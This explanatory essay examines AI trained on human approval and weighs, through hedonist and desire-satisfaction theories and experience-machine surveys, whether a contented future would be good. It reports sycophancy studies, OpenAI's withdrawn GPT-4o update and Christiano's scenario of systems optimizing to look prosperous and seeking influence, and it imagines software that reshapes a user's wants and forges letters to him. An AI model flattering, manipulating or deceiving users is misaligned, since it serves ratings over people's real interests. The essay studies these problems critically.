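# AI that optimizes for approval, and whether a contented future would be a good one

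## What approval-optimizing AI is and what future it might lead to

An approval-optimizing AI is one whose developers select its behaviour, in training or later tuning, for how well people react to it. Chat assistants and social media feeds both fit this description to some degree. This causes no trouble for many tasks, such as writing a spreadsheet formula, where the user can see at once whether the result works. It causes trouble when people like an answer, a product or a way of living that does them little good. If such systems supplied most of what people read, watch, buy and talk to, the world might be rich and peaceful, with nearly everyone feeling satisfied. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that world would be a success, a mild shortfall or a major loss.

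A small example of the gap comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One person asked whether it was all right to leave trash hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for having looked for a bin. The human reply that other readers voted up explained that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to carry their trash home. Most people would enjoy ChatGPT's answer more, but the human reply tells them what to do next time.

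This was not an isolated case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from that forum, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models found the writer not at fault 51% of the time. The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was instructed either to approve of their conduct or to condemn it. People who got the approving version rated its answers about 9% higher and were about 10% less willing afterwards to apologise or make amends. The comparison is imperfect because the condemning version was told to call the conduct unjustified whatever the facts, so part of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being scolded. Still, the version people rated higher also left them less willing to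 repair the relationship, and a developer who trains only on ratings would not see that effect.

### Four approval signals

An approval signal is any measure of a person's reaction that developers train or tune a system to raise. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- Requests: whether the system did what the person asked. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for assistants built around long-term wellbeing, observe that developers commonly define helpfulness this way, as complying unless a safety rule forbids it.
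- Ratings: the person's verdict on what came back, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers shown side by side.
- Engagement: what people do, whatever they say about it. How long they stay, how often they return, whether they keep paying.
- Reported mood: what people answer when someone asks how they feel, or how satisfied they are with their lives.

These can conflict for the same person within a day. A novelist may ask for a blunt critique, get one, and give it one star. A teenager may scroll through an app until two in the morning and say in a survey the next day that it makes her miserable.

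One defence of optimizing for engagement uses the economic idea of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they really want. On this view, if people keep using a product, it must be good for them. Lehman (2023), in *Machine Love*, argues that this stops making sense once companies can make things more attractive than their benefits warrant. In Lehman's toy simulation, a software agent wanders a grid looking for squares that meet its needs, which follow the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ordering from shelter through belonging to self-realization. In the friendly version, the most attractive squares are also the ones that meet needs fastest. In the hostile version, Lehman adds squares that look like excellent sources of belonging but supply very little of it, and the agent's progress suffers. This result follows almost directly from Lehman's rule that the agent returns to the most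 attractive square it remembers, so the simulation makes the worry precise but isn't much evidence that people behave this way.

### How a model learns from ratings

Chat assistants start as programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of it. Developers then shape their behaviour, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second program on those marks to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model over many rounds until it more often produces answers that the second program scores highly. The marks don't record why a rater liked an answer or what happened to anyone who acted on it.

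If raters like agreement, the procedure yields agreement. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Cheng and colleagues give the case of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them. The reply is sycophantic even though it contradicts the user's stated belief, because it tells them what they hoped to hear.

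OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, but began withdrawing it three days later because it was flattering people, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of clicks, had each looked good separately but had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

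### Contentment, flourishing and wellbeing

To say that what people approve of differs from what is good for them, one needs some idea of what is good for them. Contentment is feeling good about one's life, or being satisfied with it, whatever else is true of it. Flourishing is having a life that goes well in other ways too, and accounts of it usually include knowledge, close relationships, achievement, autonomy and the use of one's abilities. Researchers who measure flourishing use a slightly different list, which *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) summarizes as health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. On that list, contentment is only one part of flourishing.

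Wellbeing is the neutral word for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have three main theories of what it consists of, and the example of a man whose friends secretly despise him shows how the theories differ.

Hedonism is the theory that only the quality of a person's experience makes their life go well or badly. According to hedonism, if the contempt never affects how anything feels to the man, it doesn't make his life worse.

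According to desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, in some specified sense of "want". So if a man wants real friends and doesn't have them, his life goes worse even if he never finds out.

According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. If friendship is on the list, a man without friends lacks something good, and he would still lack it if he stopped caring about having friends.

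None of these theories gives much reason to trust a five-star rating. Even a hedonist can object to an app that makes an evening pleasant but leads to a decade of loneliness. Much of the criticism of current AI systems, including most of what Anderson and colleagues say about short-term approval, concerns this conflict between the short run and the long run, and people who disagree about the nature of wellbeing can all accept it. The theories disagree more when the good feeling lasts.

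### The contented future and its four cases

The contented future is a lasting, prosperous future in which nearly everyone is satisfied with what AI provides. Humanity has not gone extinct, and no robot army has taken over. Diseases are rare and nobody is poor. This future resembles what MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its glaring flaws. But unlike that term, the definition here leaves open how people came to be satisfied, which could happen in at least four ways.

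**Chosen ease.** People who know the alternatives freely choose comfortable, undemanding lives and enjoy them. Marta used to be a surveyor, but machines do the surveying now. She gets up late, swims, has a long lunch with her sister and spends the evening playing cards. She once spent two years learning to carve stone and was getting good at it, but she stopped because she preferred cards. Her AI would help her start again tomorrow if she asked. She can accurately describe what she is passing up, and she would still make the same choice.

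**High ratings, poor lives.** People approve of each interaction, but they later judge that their lives went no better for it, or went worse. In the morning, Daniel asks his assistant about a quarrel with his brother, and it tells him he has every right to be hurt. After lunch, it praises his plan for a restaurant. That night he enjoys talking to it for three hours, and he sincerely gives every conversation top marks. At fifty, he has not spoken to his brother for nine years, he has no restaurant, and he strongly wishes that something or somebody had argued with him.

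**Shaped wants.** In this future, AI has changed people's wants to ones that are easy to satisfy, and it satisfies them. At twelve, Ines wanted to play the cello in an orchestra. Learning the cello takes years and is often frustrating, and the software that planned her lessons scored better on days when she played short composing games instead, so it offered her slightly more of them each month. At thirty, she wants the games, gets as many as she likes, and enjoys them. Nobody has ever lied to her or refused her anything, and she doesn't regret the cello because she no longer wants to play it.

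**Engineered mood.** People feel good whatever happens in their lives, because their moods or surroundings are controlled. Tomas's apartment adjusts the light, the music and his daily dose of a drug to keep him cheerful. He reports feeling nine out of ten every week, including the week his marriage ended. The apartment's software also writes him warm letters in the name of his daughter, who stopped writing two years ago.

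Ines, whose wants were shaped, gets what she wants. Tomas, whose mood was engineered, mostly doesn't, but feels fine anyway. This difference matters a good deal to a desire-satisfaction theorist and hardly at all to a hedonist. We can also separate the cases by asking whether each person would be glad of how things went if they knew all the facts. Marta would say yes and Daniel would say no, and both answers seem informative. Ines would also say yes, but her answer rests on preferences produced by the process under suspicion. Tomas's answer would depend on whether he was still on the drug when asked.

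A real society could contain all four, and one person could gradually move from one to another. A good objection to Tomas's life may not apply to Marta's.

### Huxley and Christiano

The best-known picture of a contented future is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a novel about a World State that keeps its citizens happy by shaping what they want and how they feel. In the second chapter, nurses set roses and picture books in front of crawling infants of a low caste, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The official in charge explains that planners once taught the lower castes to love nature so that they would pay for transport to the countryside, but enjoying flowers didn't require them to buy anything else. The planners now teach them to hate the countryside and love country sports, which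 need equipment. Citizens take a drug called soma for any distress that remains.

Mustapha Mond, one of the state's Controllers, defends the arrangement by saying that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." Huxley has him agree that *Othello* is better than the state's entertainments and admit that he sometimes regrets giving up his own scientific work, but Mond thinks stability and happiness are worth these losses. He also cites evidence from within the fiction: when the state cut Ireland's working day to four hours, the result was unrest and heavier use of soma.

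Huxley's world has planners who know what they are doing. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how something partly similar could come about without planners. He starts from a difference between two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work. Trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast between raising people's reported life satisfaction and actually helping them live good lives. Machine learning makes the measurable goal in each pair much easier to pursue, since it can search through vastly more strategies than a person could.

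For a while people notice when the measures go wrong and patch them. But as the systems grow more complicated, the patching also has to rely on trial and error against some measure, and human intentions have less and less influence on what happens. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong, partly because the systems are optimizing for looking prosperous, among other things. Christiano's world is less contented than Huxley's, since many people in it vaguely sense that something is wrong. The essay's second half describes a further danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which could end in sudden and obvious catastrophe.

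Whether a contented future would be a loss is a separate question from whether AI is likely to lead there. The first is about value, and forecasts can't answer it. A hedonist might expect AI to lead to Tomas's apartment and feel no alarm, while an objective-list theorist might find the apartment appalling and think it will never exist. The second question is about technology, incentives and politics. In the comments under Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that such in-between worlds would last. He argued that people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to undo the manipulation, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's argument is stronger for Daniel, who would want the manipulation undone, than for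 Ines, who has nothing she wants to reverse.

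## The hedonist view: if people feel good, their lives go well

Hedonists have the least trouble accepting a contented future as a good one. If only experience counts, and nearly everyone feels good for as long as they live, then nearly everyone's life goes well. Crisp (2016), in *Theories of Well-being*, traces the view to Plato's *Protagoras* and names Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer, as perhaps its best-known recent defender. Crisp also distinguishes it from the psychological claim that people always pursue whatever they expect to please them most. A hedonist about wellbeing can accept that people pursue money, revenge and high scores for their own sake, while holding that these things benefit them only if they feel better as a result.

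In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham proposed measuring pleasures by how intense, long-lasting, certain and near they are, and by whether more pleasure or some pain tends to follow. He didn't count how noble a pleasure is. He later wrote that the children's game push-pin was worth as much as music and poetry, and worth more if it gave more pleasure.

### The novelist who enjoys nothing

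Much of hedonism's appeal comes from taking something that people think is good, removing all the enjoyment from it, and looking at what remains. Crisp, in *Perfectionism and Hedonism*, imagines a woman who writes a great novel out of a sense of duty to art. She enjoys neither the writing nor the praise afterwards, though she doesn't suffer either. Crisp accepts that her life displays impressive human abilities but doubts that it is good *for her*. The same doubt seems to arise about friendship if neither friend ever feels warmth or comfort in the other's company, and about knowledge that never interests the person who has it.

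In another of Crisp's examples, a soul in heaven is waiting for a life on Earth, and only two are left. One is an oyster's life, with ten years of mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The other is a plant's life, with no experience, but the angel in charge will make it as long as the soul likes. Many people feel that no length of time could make the plant's life worth having. Crisp uses the example to argue against the philosopher Robin Attfield, who thinks that any living thing does well by developing the capacities of its species, whether or not it can feel.

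These examples support the claim that a life without any enjoyment isn't good for the person living it. But hedonists need to show that enjoyment is the *only* thing that makes a life good. Someone could think that writing a great novel benefits the novelist only if she enjoys it, but that if she does, it benefits her more than the enjoyment alone would. The example of the joyless novelist doesn't rule this out.

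Crisp tries to explain why people would value achievement for its own sake even if only pleasure mattered. Stone Age hunters who cared about achievement probably brought home more food and won more esteem, so human groups may have come to prize it. People who aim at an accomplishment also often enjoy themselves more than people who aim at enjoyment. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, objects that explanations like this leave two things unclear: how a useful desire turned into the feeling that achievement is good for people in general, and which of our feelings about wellbeing can't be explained away in the same way. Evolution presumably also explains why people think pleasure is good. A hedonist can reply that we know agony is bad from feeling it, without needing an intuition. That seems right about agony, but it doesn't show that nothing else is bad.

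### What hedonism implies for the four cases

On the hedonist view, Tomas, whose apartment and daily drug keep him cheerful, may have an excellent life. The end of his marriage and the letters that software forges in his daughter's name don't make his life worse, so long as he never feels any worse. Hedonists' worries about him are practical. The drug might stop working, or he might write down "nine out of ten" every week without feeling it. His daughter's experiences matter too, but if she is miserable, that makes her life worse rather than his.

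For a hedonist, if most of Daniel's years with his flattering assistant were dull or anxious, his life went badly despite his high ratings. But his regret at fifty doesn't count either, except as an unpleasant feeling. If the years were pleasant, the hedonist would have to tell Daniel that his life went better than he thinks, which is not how most people who find his case disturbing would describe it.

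Ines's software steered her from the cello to composing games. A hedonist asks only which would have felt better, which for the cello means weighing the years of scales against the evenings in an orchestra. That software changed what she wanted doesn't matter. On this view, Marta, who gave up stone carving for swimming and cards, is doing well if she enjoys her days as much as she thinks she does. Her choice doesn't prove that she does, because people can want things more than they like them.

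### Pearce's proposal and Mill's higher pleasures

If what matters is how people feel, the obvious approach is to change their feelings directly. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise people's baseline mood, the level they tend to return to when nothing much is happening.

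Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss", in which moods would still rise and fall with events, but the low points would be better than the best moments people have now. For example, if moods today run from −10 to 10, they would run from 20 to 40. The variation matters because a person who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would have little reason to take their hand off a stove, or to mind a friend's bad news.

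Pearce's plan is an improvement on Tomas's apartment even by hedonist standards. In the apartment, Tomas's mood is the same in good weeks and bad, so he can't learn anything from it. On Pearce's plan, he would feel noticeably less wonderful when his marriage ended and when his daughter stopped writing, and he might do something about it. It's hard to say whether a drop from 40 to 20 could serve the same purpose as grief or fear, since no human being has had a mind like that. The plan also wouldn't satisfy someone who minds that the letters are forged.

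John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, gave a different answer to the objection that hedonism seems to be a philosophy for swine, with every good reduced to one common measure. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2006) describes this as one of the two objections behind hedonism's decline. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He held that one pleasure is higher than another if people who know both would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any quantity of the other. This is why he wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied."

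By Mill's standard, which is stricter than Bentham's, a future full of pleasant games could be a poor one. But Marta's case is a problem for Mill, because she knows both carving and cards and prefers cards. He thought that people who abandon higher pleasures have usually already lost the capacity for them, but Marta was still getting better at carving when she stopped. He also thought that the majority decides when experienced judges disagree. If most people who knew both agreed with Marta, his test would rank cards at least as high as carving.

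It is also unclear whether Mill's theory is still hedonism. If higher pleasures are better because of how they feel, reading philosophy may not be better than a hot bath, and for plenty of people it probably isn't. If they are better because they use the intellect, then something other than feeling is making the life better. Willem van der Deijl defends a view close to Mill's but drops the claim that only pleasure counts. He holds that novelty, compassion and beauty in a person's experience also add to their wellbeing, but that nothing outside their experience does. Tomas's unvarying cheer would score badly by this measure, though a better machine could give him experiences with those qualities.

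### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks what is wrong with the best possible machine for producing experiences. Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, you would think it was all really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside and look after them.

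Nozick expected readers to refuse the experience machine, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave or kind or witty. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. In a later version, from 1989, the choice is for the rest of one's life.

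Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out the argument that philosophers have built on this story, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains the inference on which it ends. In plain words it goes like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better from the inside than life outside it. (This is part of the story.)
2. Even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer life outside.
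3. The best explanation for their preference is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people in this way is that contact with reality really is good for a person in itself.
5. So something besides experience makes lives go better, and hedonism is false.

Step 2 is a claim about what people say, so a survey can test it. A better explanation of the same answers would weaken steps 3 and 4.

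Bramble thinks Nozick had a shorter argument in mind: plugging in would not be best for you, hedonism implies that it would be, so hedonism is false. On this reading, Nozick asks what you would choose only to help you see that the life in the tank isn't the best one. Nozick did write in 1989 that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. He also gave an example without a machine, in which few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction if critics secretly sneered at the child's art, the spouse was having affairs and the grandchildren's affection was an act. Tomas's forged letters are a similar deception.

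### Do people refuse because they value reality?

Most people turn down the original offer. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 84% preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that were beside the point because they rejected the terms of the scenario. Some, for example, worried that the machine might not work properly.

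Another possibility is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers. One group had reliable, expensive service, and the other had cheaper service with more power cuts. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group picked the combination they already had, and only 6% picked the other group's. People may be even more attached to their current lives than to their electricity service.

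The legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one could check for this by reversing Nozick's story, and Felipe De Brigard later tried it. For his paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked undergraduates to imagine learning that, because of a mistake, their whole life so far had been a simulation, and then asked whether they would want to be unplugged. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those told nothing about their real life wanted to return to it, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

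Each of these groups had only 24 students, so two people changing their minds would move a result by eight percentage points. De Brigard also didn't give the original scenario to a comparable group. And we can't learn much from the prison version, since preferring a pleasant illusion to prison is consistent with nearly any theory of wellbeing.

The Monaco case is more interesting because the life there is real and sounds at least as enjoyable, so hedonists and Nozick's followers should both expect people to leave the machine. Half chose to stay. They seem to have cared about something other than pleasure or reality, and De Brigard thinks it was the life they were used to.

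Weijers tried to keep familiarity from influencing the choice by asking students about a stranger. The stranger, Boris, learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on his family and society, assume that the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for Boris himself. Of 77 students, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's.

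Status quo bias may account for less of this big change than it seems. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a later set of slides, breaks down the difference of about 40 points. Removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story, while still asking people about themselves, accounts for 16 points. Asking about a stranger adds 12, and only the last 12 come from splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, and Weijers tentatively guesses that the bias accounts for about 25 points in all, which still leaves a good part of the change with some other source.

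### Basil Smith's objection about relationships

Basil Smith, in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), objected that De Brigard's students had more to lose than a familiar routine. As far as they could tell, leaving the simulation meant leaving every friend and relative they had ever known. Nozick's original story doesn't make clear that people who plug in would lose their relationships too. Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries. In a version that stressed having to start life again in reality, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's nearest equivalent. Weijers accepts that the mismatch between De Brigard's scenario and Nozick's may have made status quo bias look larger than it was, though he thinks some bias would remain.

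Weijers's 2018 experiments support Smith on relationships. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062, and 42% said accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68% said they should accept. People seem to value reality partly for the particular people in it, since their friends' departure shouldn't matter so much if they valued contact with reality purely for its own sake.

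Smith also objected more broadly that surveys can't test a thought experiment like this, because people filling in a form aren't in the same state of mind as someone who really faces the choice. This is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts of what people would do. It is a weaker objection when the question is what would be good for someone, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy may be right that people judge this better when they are calm.

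### Pills, and whether philosophers do better

For the contented future, the most relevant experiment may be one that leaves out the tank. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compared the machine with an "experience pill", which makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. (They also tried a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, but that changes what people can do as well as how they feel, so it is further from Nozick's question.)

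People who take the pill stay in touch with the world, so agreeing to take it isn't the same as agreeing to live in an illusion. But their feelings may no longer fit their circumstances. Tomas has this problem when he feels wonderful in the week his marriage ends. About half of the participants were willing to accept this mismatch, which suggests that people would resist engineered moods less if their surroundings weren't engineered too.

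Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2019) tested whether professional philosophers are better at this than other people, and found little evidence that they are. Philosophers also gave inconsistent answers across different versions of the story, though slightly less often than non-philosophers. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the non-philosophers either ignored the terms of the story or imagined things that weren't in it. One philosopher explained the choice by mentioning a girlfriend who "would be sad". So the 77% in the PhilPapers survey is weaker evidence than it looks.

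### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that the people who sent Boris into the machine needn't have been hedonists. They could have thought that living in reality was good for him, but that the far greater pleasure he would have in the machine was worth more. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". It fits De Brigard's results, since many more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco.

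To separate the two views, Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this omission is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choice, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality matters in itself.

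A harder problem is that people could choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should then choose it, including a hedonist who isn't completely certain of hedonism. So Rowland's 90% is good evidence that people give contact with reality *some* weight, but it can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), make a different objection to comparisons like this. Someone who makes a real scientific discovery helps others, unlike someone who only seems to make one in a tank. When we say that the real life is better, we may be praising it morally without noticing that we are no longer judging how good it is for the person living it. This explanation is plausible for great discoveries, but less so for Nozick's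 deceived child, whose life seems worse *for the child* even if we suppose that the child does as much good for others as anybody else.

Status quo bias weakens one argument against hedonism, the one that starts from people's refusal to plug in. If people cling to whatever life they have, then their clinging to a real one is poor evidence that its being real is what makes it good. But weakening that argument doesn't show that hedonism is true, and Weijers himself concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence either way. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) is a more confident title, but his experiments can't support it, because the students who turned down Monaco for the life they knew weren't maximizing pleasure either. Bramble's shorter argument doesn't depend on what anyone would choose. A person who knows about status quo bias can still look at Tomas's life, or the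 deceived child's, and judge that it isn't the best one available. Hedonists need an independent reason to distrust that judgement, which is why Crisp's story about Stone Age hunters matters to them.

### Why a hedonist might still be disappointed

A hedonist could believe people in a contented future who say they are satisfied and still think that future had gone badly, because being satisfied with life doesn't require feeling anything very intense. Marta's days are pleasant, but a long lunch and a game of cards are not close to the best experiences a human brain can have, let alone a brain improved by Pearce's biotechnology. Suppose her average day is worth 2 on some scale of pleasure, and people could safely have days worth 40. A civilization of Martas would then have a twentieth of the happiness it could have had, for as long as it lasted. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) also puts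 pleasure first among the things a technologically mature society could offer its members.

Nobody in that civilization would complain, because nobody would know how much better they could feel. If people already rate AI systems highly for providing nice afternoons, optimizing for approval would not lead those systems to provide anything better. A hedonist would consider this a worse failing than forged letters or abandoned cellos, and the remedy would be to engineer people's moods much more.

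Most people dislike what this view implies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by K. Inglis (2021) at a Chinese university, in which participants imagined every sentient being connected to a machine that provides a constant high, like heroin, without a simulated world. Only 5.3% agreed that this would be a good future that we should want to achieve. The comparison with heroin may have put people off. Because the question asked what "we" should want to achieve, some may also have disagreed on moral grounds, rather than because they doubted that such a life would be good for the person living it. A hedonist could add that few participants had ever had the feeling they were judging.

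## The desire-satisfaction view: if people get what they want, their lives go well

Tomas wants letters from his daughter, but he gets forgeries. According to desire-satisfaction theory, this makes his life go a good deal worse, however cheerful he feels.

The theory appeals to people mainly because it lets each person set the standard for their own life. A monk who wants silence and a drummer who can't stand it may both be doing well, and nobody has to decide whether silence is better than drumming. Marta, who gave up stone carving for cards, doesn't need to justify herself, because she wants to play cards.

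The theory also accounts well for people who knowingly choose to feel worse. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being euphoric and confused. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, uses this case to introduce a halfway view, on which experiences are better for people the more they want them. On that view, refusing was better for Freud. Desire-satisfaction theorists also count desires about things outside experience, such as Tomas's desire for real letters.

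### Which desires count

The simplest version of the theory counts whatever the person wants at the time. Ben wants the curry in front of him but doesn't know it contains peanuts, which he is allergic to. Giving it to him satisfies a real desire but puts him in hospital. A defender of this version can reply that Ben also wants very much to stay out of hospital, so the curry frustrates more desire than it satisfies. Many theorists prefer to count informed desires, the ones a person would have if they knew the relevant facts, and Ben wouldn't want the curry if he knew about the peanuts.

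Some desires seem to have too little to do with a person's life to affect how well it goes. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger recovers, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery improves Parfit's life. He concludes that only desires about one's own life should count. Tomas's desire not to be deceived meets this condition, but the boundary is hard to draw. Chris Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that a team's win seems to be a good thing in the lives of many of its fans, though their desire is about the team.

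Informed desires can also be strange. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, even though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics. If his informed desires determine what is best for him, counting grass may be the better life. Some desire theorists accept this. Others reply that no real person who knew the facts would want such a thing. Parfit finds this reply inadequate, because anyone who agrees that the man would be wasting his life has already given up the theory. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also required that desires be in harmony with reason. That excludes counting grass, but someone must then judge which things are worth wanting, and the theory was attractive because it required no such judgment.

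### How far a request is from an informed desire

An AI system that does what people ask may still fall far short of satisfying their informed desires. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things developers could try to make a system follow. Suppose Priya, at the end of a bad Monday, tells her assistant to cancel everything this week.

- If it follows her instructions, it cancels her meetings, her hospital scan and her rent payment. Gabriel compares this literalism to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold.
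- If it follows her intentions, it cancels the meetings and leaves the scan and the rent alone.
- Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows. For months Priya has dropped dinners with friends whenever she was tired and watched videos instead, so the assistant cancels Thursday's dinner too.
- Her informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. Thursday is her friend's last night before moving abroad, which Priya has forgotten, so the dinner stays.
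- Her interests are what is best for her, objectively speaking. Perhaps she is tired because she works eighty hours a week. A system that served her interests might press her to stop, even if she knows the risks and wants to carry on.

(Gabriel ends with values, meaning what the system morally ought to do, which would bring in the colleagues who have to cover Priya's meetings.)

Priya might give the assistant five stars on Monday night for clearing her whole week, including dinner with a friend. Her rating would show that the assistant understood her, and perhaps that it knew her habits, but she would not get to see her friend.

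Gabriel has several objections to relying on revealed preferences. Many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour, and people's everyday choices show little about what they would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. Informed preferences avoid the mistakes that come from ignorance, but nobody can observe them directly. A developer has to use what Priya does to estimate what she would do if she knew better, and that estimate will depend on the developer's own assumptions about good reasoning.

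More information also wouldn't fix every faulty preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't a sufficient guide, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A person with an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to limited options, may already have all the facts.

### Parfit's addictive drug

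Even if we knew all of a person's informed desires, we would still need a way to combine them into a verdict on the whole life. The obvious way is to count each satisfied desire as positive and each frustrated one as negative, weight them by strength, and add them up. Parfit calls such theories summative, and he gives an example to show what is wrong with them.

Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire itself is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for more than an hour. That never happens, because Parfit gives you all the drug you need. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

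Most people would say no, and if Parfit went ahead anyway they would go on wishing he hadn't. But the wish might be fairly weak, because the addiction inconveniences them so little. If the wish has a strength of 3 and the morning craving has a strength of 10, each day the satisfied craving adds 10 and the frustrated wish subtracts 3. After forty years, or about 14,600 mornings, they are more than 100,000 points ahead. So on a summative theory Parfit has done them an enormous favour, and he would have done them a bigger one by using a more addictive drug.

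Parfit considers leaving out any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This excludes the craving, but it also excludes desires that should count. Someone in agony strongly wants the agony to stop and would much rather not have that desire. If we leave that desire out, we can't explain why the agony is bad for them.

His own solution is to count only global desires, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it as a whole. Before the injection you would prefer not to become an addict, and afterwards you would prefer to stop being one. Only these two desires count on a global theory, and addiction would frustrate both. The morning cravings don't count, because you already took them into account when you decided that you didn't want a life with thousands of them.

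A phone app that gave people forty small urges a day and relieved each one within seconds would do well on a summative theory, and it would also improve a company's engagement figures. The global test handles both this case and Daniel's better. Daniel got what he wanted from his assistant on thousands of evenings, but he didn't get the life he wanted, in which he had a restaurant and was on speaking terms with his brother.

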